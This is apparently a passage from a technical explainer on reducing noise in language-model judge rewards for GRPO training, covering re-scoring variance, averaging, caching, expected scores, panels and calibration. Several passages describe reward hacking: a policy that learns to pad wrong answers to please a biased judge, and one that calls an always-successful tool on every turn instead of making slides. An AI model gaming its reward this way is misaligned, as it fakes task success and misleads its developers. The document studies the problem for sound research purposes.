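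1. Compute the variance of each response's repeated scores, and average it over all responses. This is the re-scoring variance.
2. Pick one score per response at random, as if the judge had been called only once, and compute the variance across the responses to each prompt. The average over all possible picks is the observed spread.
3. Subtract the first number from the second to get the response spread, and divide the result by the first number to get the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

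Suppose two judges each score four responses to one prompt three times:

| Response | First judge | Average | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 7, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 5, 4, 6 | 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| C | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 7 |
| D | 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 5, 6, 4 | 5 |

Both judges have a re-scoring variance of 1. The first judge's observed spread is 4, so its response spread is 4 − 1 = 3 and its SNR is 3. The second judge's observed spread is 4/3, so its response spread is 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 and its SNR is 1/3. Three quarters of the variance in the second judge's rewards would be noise, even though its averages seem to separate the responses.

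A real test needs many prompts, but it uses far fewer judge calls than training. With 100 prompts, eight responses each and five calls per response, it takes 4,000 calls, about 4% of what a 100-step run in the twelve-judge study needed.

Chen and colleagues call the SNR an imperfect diagnostic, but found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. They give no correlation or cut-off for this. They use the SNR to reject noisy set-ups when they change the judge, its prompt, its reasoning effort or the number of criteria per call. A rising reward is weak evidence of a better model, since a judge with an exploitable bias can have a high SNR and a reward that climbs steadily.

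### Temperature zero and stored scores

For a judge that replies with one word, setting the temperature to zero gives the verdict that a majority vote over infinitely many calls would reach, without the extra calls. This greatly reduced flip rates in Yagubyan's trials, although GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one item.

Temperature zero can also remove useful differences between rewards. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a judge would accept one response 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. The second response has the higher expected reward. At temperature zero both always get a reward of 1, so the update can't favour either. If the first response is wrong, the judge now accepts it every time instead of 60% of the time.

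Caching means storing each score with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and reusing the score when the same text comes up again. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) did this in *Learning to Present*, where they used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide decks and Claude Opus 4.6 to score the design of each slide.

Caching suits this task because the reward for each action includes the change in the deck's overall quality score, and most slides stay the same from one action to the next. Reusing the stored scores for untouched slides keeps those slides from affecting that change. If the judge scored them again, it might rate them differently, and the policy would gain or lose reward for changes it never made.

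On tasks where the judge scores one long response at a time, the same text rarely comes up twice, so caching does little. Caching also makes the first verdict permanent. If a judge accepts a certain wrong response 60% of the time, the cache has a 60% chance of storing an acceptance. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam did not train a model without the cache, so they can't say how much it helped.

They also reduced noise by combining the judge's scores with checks made by ordinary code. Three of the reward's six parts depend on a language model, and they put the standard deviation of the noise in each of those three at about 0.10. In the combined reward it is about 0.03, roughly a third of that, although they describe the reduction as an order of magnitude. Adding steady parts dilutes the judge's signal as well as its noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only if those parts also differ between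 responses.

The steady parts of the reward can also be faulty. One tool in this environment always reported success, so each call earned the policy a reward of 0.01. After 1,000 steps, the policy called that tool on all 35 turns and made no slides.

### Averaging over several calls

Averaging *K* independent scores of the same response divides the re-scoring variance by *K*. The spread between responses stays the same, so the SNR is *K* times higher. Five calls raise an SNR of 0.2 to 1. In a group of eight, a response one standard deviation from the group's average would then get an advantage with the correct sign about 86% of the time, up from 68%.

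Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question has one correct response and three worse ones, and the judge has to give the correct one the highest score. GPT-5.4 did so 71.7% of the time with one call per response and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight. Most of the gain came from the first three calls. Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for reading the prompt once.

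Some of that gain comes from having fewer ties, which the test counts as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, breaking ties at random would have raised the two results to about 81.9% and 83.8%, leaving a gain of only two points. That assumption is extreme, but the improvement in judgement is probably smaller than ten points.

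Averaging helped smaller judges most. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose by 14.4 points to 79.2%, at 1.2 times the cost of a single call to the full model. GPT-5.4 nano gained 19.1 points but reached only 71.4%.

Close decisions need many more calls. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority of three matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of eleven 95%. For the 15 tasks with the highest flip rates, it took 15 votes to reach 90% agreement, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These percentages measure how well a few votes predict the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

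Collecting eleven votes per response would require about 58 million verdicts in a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Teams that run their own judges need more hardware to collect more votes. In the first reinforcement learning stage for the smaller *Thomson* model, Chen and colleagues used 32 processors for judging and 96 for training. If the judging processors were already fully busy, making four calls per judgement instead of one would require 128 of them.

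The same money could buy more responses per prompt instead. Let *g* be the cost of generating a response and *c* the cost of one judge call. A standard result for two-stage sampling gives the best number of calls per response as roughly

$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{g/c}{\text{SNR}}}$$

This ignores GRPO's division by the standard deviation and assumes each response carries about the same weight in the update. When generating and judging take the same amount of compute, a judge with an SNR of 1 should score each response once, and a judge with an SNR of 0.2 about twice. If generation takes ten times as much compute as judging, the noisier judge should score each response about seven times.

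### Averaging a biased judge

Suppose a judge accepts a padded wrong response 60% of the time and a terse correct one 40%. The table shows the effect of using the average of several verdicts as the reward. The last column shows how much higher the average advantage is for wrong responses than for correct ones, in a large group with equal numbers of both.

| Calls per response | Wrong response scores higher | Tie | Correct response scores higher | Lead of wrong responses |
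|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 0.4 |
| 11 | 77% | 11% | 12% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8 |

The wrong response's expected reward is 0.2 higher in every row. With one call, noise often hides that difference. Averaging several calls reduces the noise, so the wrong response gets the higher score more consistently. GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation, and the policy learns more quickly to pad its answers.

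The same effect limits how much averaging can improve accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to only 77.5% with sixteen. They attribute the levelling-off to biases that recur on the harder examples.

The amount of noise in a judge's scores is also a weak guide to where its errors are. Lail and Markham tried using the variance of a small judge's scores to decide when to consult a larger one. The variance predicted the small judge's mistakes with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best blend of the two judges scored 80.2% on held-out questions, no better than averaging the larger judge's scores alone.

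Changing the prompt worked better. Lail and Markham added one sentence on what mattered for each type of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer in mathematics. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and 2.1 points with eight, at almost no cost. Averaging eight calls had already removed most of the noise, so the added sentence probably corrected some errors that the judge would otherwise have repeated.

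### Reading the expected score

A judge's choice of score is a random draw from probabilities that the software has already computed. If the developer can read these probabilities, one call is enough to compute the average score that many draws would give:

$$\text{expected score} = \sum_s s \, p(s)$$

where *p(s)* is the probability of score *s*. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5 gets an expected score of 4.4. Ordinary sampling would return 4 on some calls and 5 on others.

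The method removes randomness from the score but not from any explanation the judge writes first. Some providers also don't return the probabilities, or do so only for the few most likely tokens. Kwok and colleagues used a scale of 20 letters because Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for at most 20 tokens.

They scored one pair of attempts at a database task 100 times. Only one of the two attempts was correct.

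| Type of score | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected score turned most of the ties into correct rankings, but it also produced wrong rankings where there had been none. Unlike a tie, a wrong ranking pushes the policy towards the worse attempt. The correct rankings far outnumber the wrong ones, so the average update should still improve.

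*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used expected scores to reduce a different kind of inconsistency, in which a judge's scores for two responses contradict its verdict when it compares them directly. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of contradictory pairs fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of the drop may come simply from having fewer ties, because Wang and colleagues count equal scores as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison picks a winner.

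For direct comparisons, they showed each pair in both orders and added up the probabilities of each outcome. This helped reduce contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or ties that did not carry over from one pair to the next. Their share fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Combining the two orders also addresses the systematic bias toward whichever response comes first. Neither percentage measures whether the judge gives the same verdict on identical input.

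Kwok and colleagues also tested expected scores in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems, adding the judge's expected score for the quality of the reasoning to a reward for correct answers and formatting. Averaged over three runs, the policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps than without a judge. Because the comparison had no judge, the gain could come from judging the reasoning rather than from using expected scores.

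### Panels and their disagreements

Combining scores from different judges can cancel errors that one judge would repeat, as long as the judges don't share those errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues tested two-judge panels as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. They also tried two additions to a plain average of the judges' scores.

The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of its score, computed from its token probabilities. The second removes a response from the update if the judges' ratings differ by more than about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It does this by replacing the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, which makes the response's advantage zero.

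| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 |
| The same, disagreements removed | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| The same, disagreements removed | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, plain average, disagreements removed | 29.5 |

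A plain average of two judges did worse than the better judge alone. The best reward combined both additions and beat each judge used alone by at least 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini both supplied some of the rewards and graded the test, but this reward still came first when a judge from another model family regraded the answers.

The results are too erratic to show how much each addition contributes. Removing disagreements raised the score of one plain average by four points but left another below both of its judges. The effect of the cut-off was also uneven. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the score was 31.4 with no responses removed, 27.3 with about 2% removed, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. Differences between training runs could easily produce such jumps, and the published margins of error account only for the choice of test questions. Liu and colleagues also chose the cut-off using questions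 from the test. On science questions, where they trained with five random seeds, the best panel scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A panel needs at least one call per judge for every response. Removing disagreements can also discard useful information, because the judges may disagree when only one of them has detected a dangerous mistake.

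### Calibrated rewards

A reward is calibrated if its values match how often responses are correct, so that about 80% of responses with a reward of 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such a reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems without showing the judge reference answers.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model with an added output layer that gives the probability that an answer is correct, without writing any text. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the two results. A final step adjusts the averaged probability *p*:

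$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to labelled responses. The paper's summary mentions about a hundred labels, but the reward used in training was fitted to 1,024.

They compared it with four alternatives, including an ordinary judge that used the same underlying model and read the probabilities of the answer options. They trained each policy for 100 steps and tested it on MATH-500.

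| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| New judge | 76.8% |
| Match with the reference answer | 76.9% |

The new judge did about as well as the reference answers. It scored 1.3 points higher than the ordinary judge, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, so it's unclear which judge trains the better policy. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because both judges used the same averaging over orders and the same final adjustment. They differed in how they produced their probabilities.

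As long as *a* is positive, the final adjustment changes the size of the gap between two responses' rewards but not which reward is higher. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained without dividing by the standard deviation, so larger gaps led to larger updates. Dividing would have removed some of the information about gap size.

Calibration can also fail when the problems change. In the labelled data, 36% of responses were correct. Suppose a certain kind of response was right half the time there, so its calibrated reward is 0.5. If only 17% of responses are correct on a harder set of problems, and correct and wrong responses otherwise look the same as before, that kind of response would be right only about 27% of the time but would still receive a reward of 0.5.

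Agnihotri and Kapoor saw a similar result when they trained only on problems that the policy usually failed. The judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, while 17% of the answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1%, and one trained on the same problems with reference answers reached 75.3%, a gap that was also within the margin of error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

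### Correcting for known error rates

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a developer who knows the judge's average error rates can correct the reward directly. If FPR is the false-positive rate and *J* is Youden's J, the corrected reward is

$$r' = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. If a judge accepts 95% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted response gets about 1.07 and a rejected one about −0.27. The correction widens the gap between the rewards for acceptance and rejection from 1 to 1.33, which increases the noise by the same factor, and it doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

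GRPO's usual normalisation cancels this correction completely, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards in a group. To have any effect, the correction must come after the normalisation or use error rates that differ between responses in the same group. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction restores the weight of tasks with poor judges. Without the correction, a task with a J of 0.5 would have half the influence it should.

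Cai and colleagues derived two corrections for noisy verifiers and report that both improved GRPO training on maths problems. One needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers.

Corrections of this kind depend on the judge's error rates staying constant. Once the policy has learned to exploit the judge, a correction based on the old rates would be wrong, and one based on the new rates might divide by a J close to zero.
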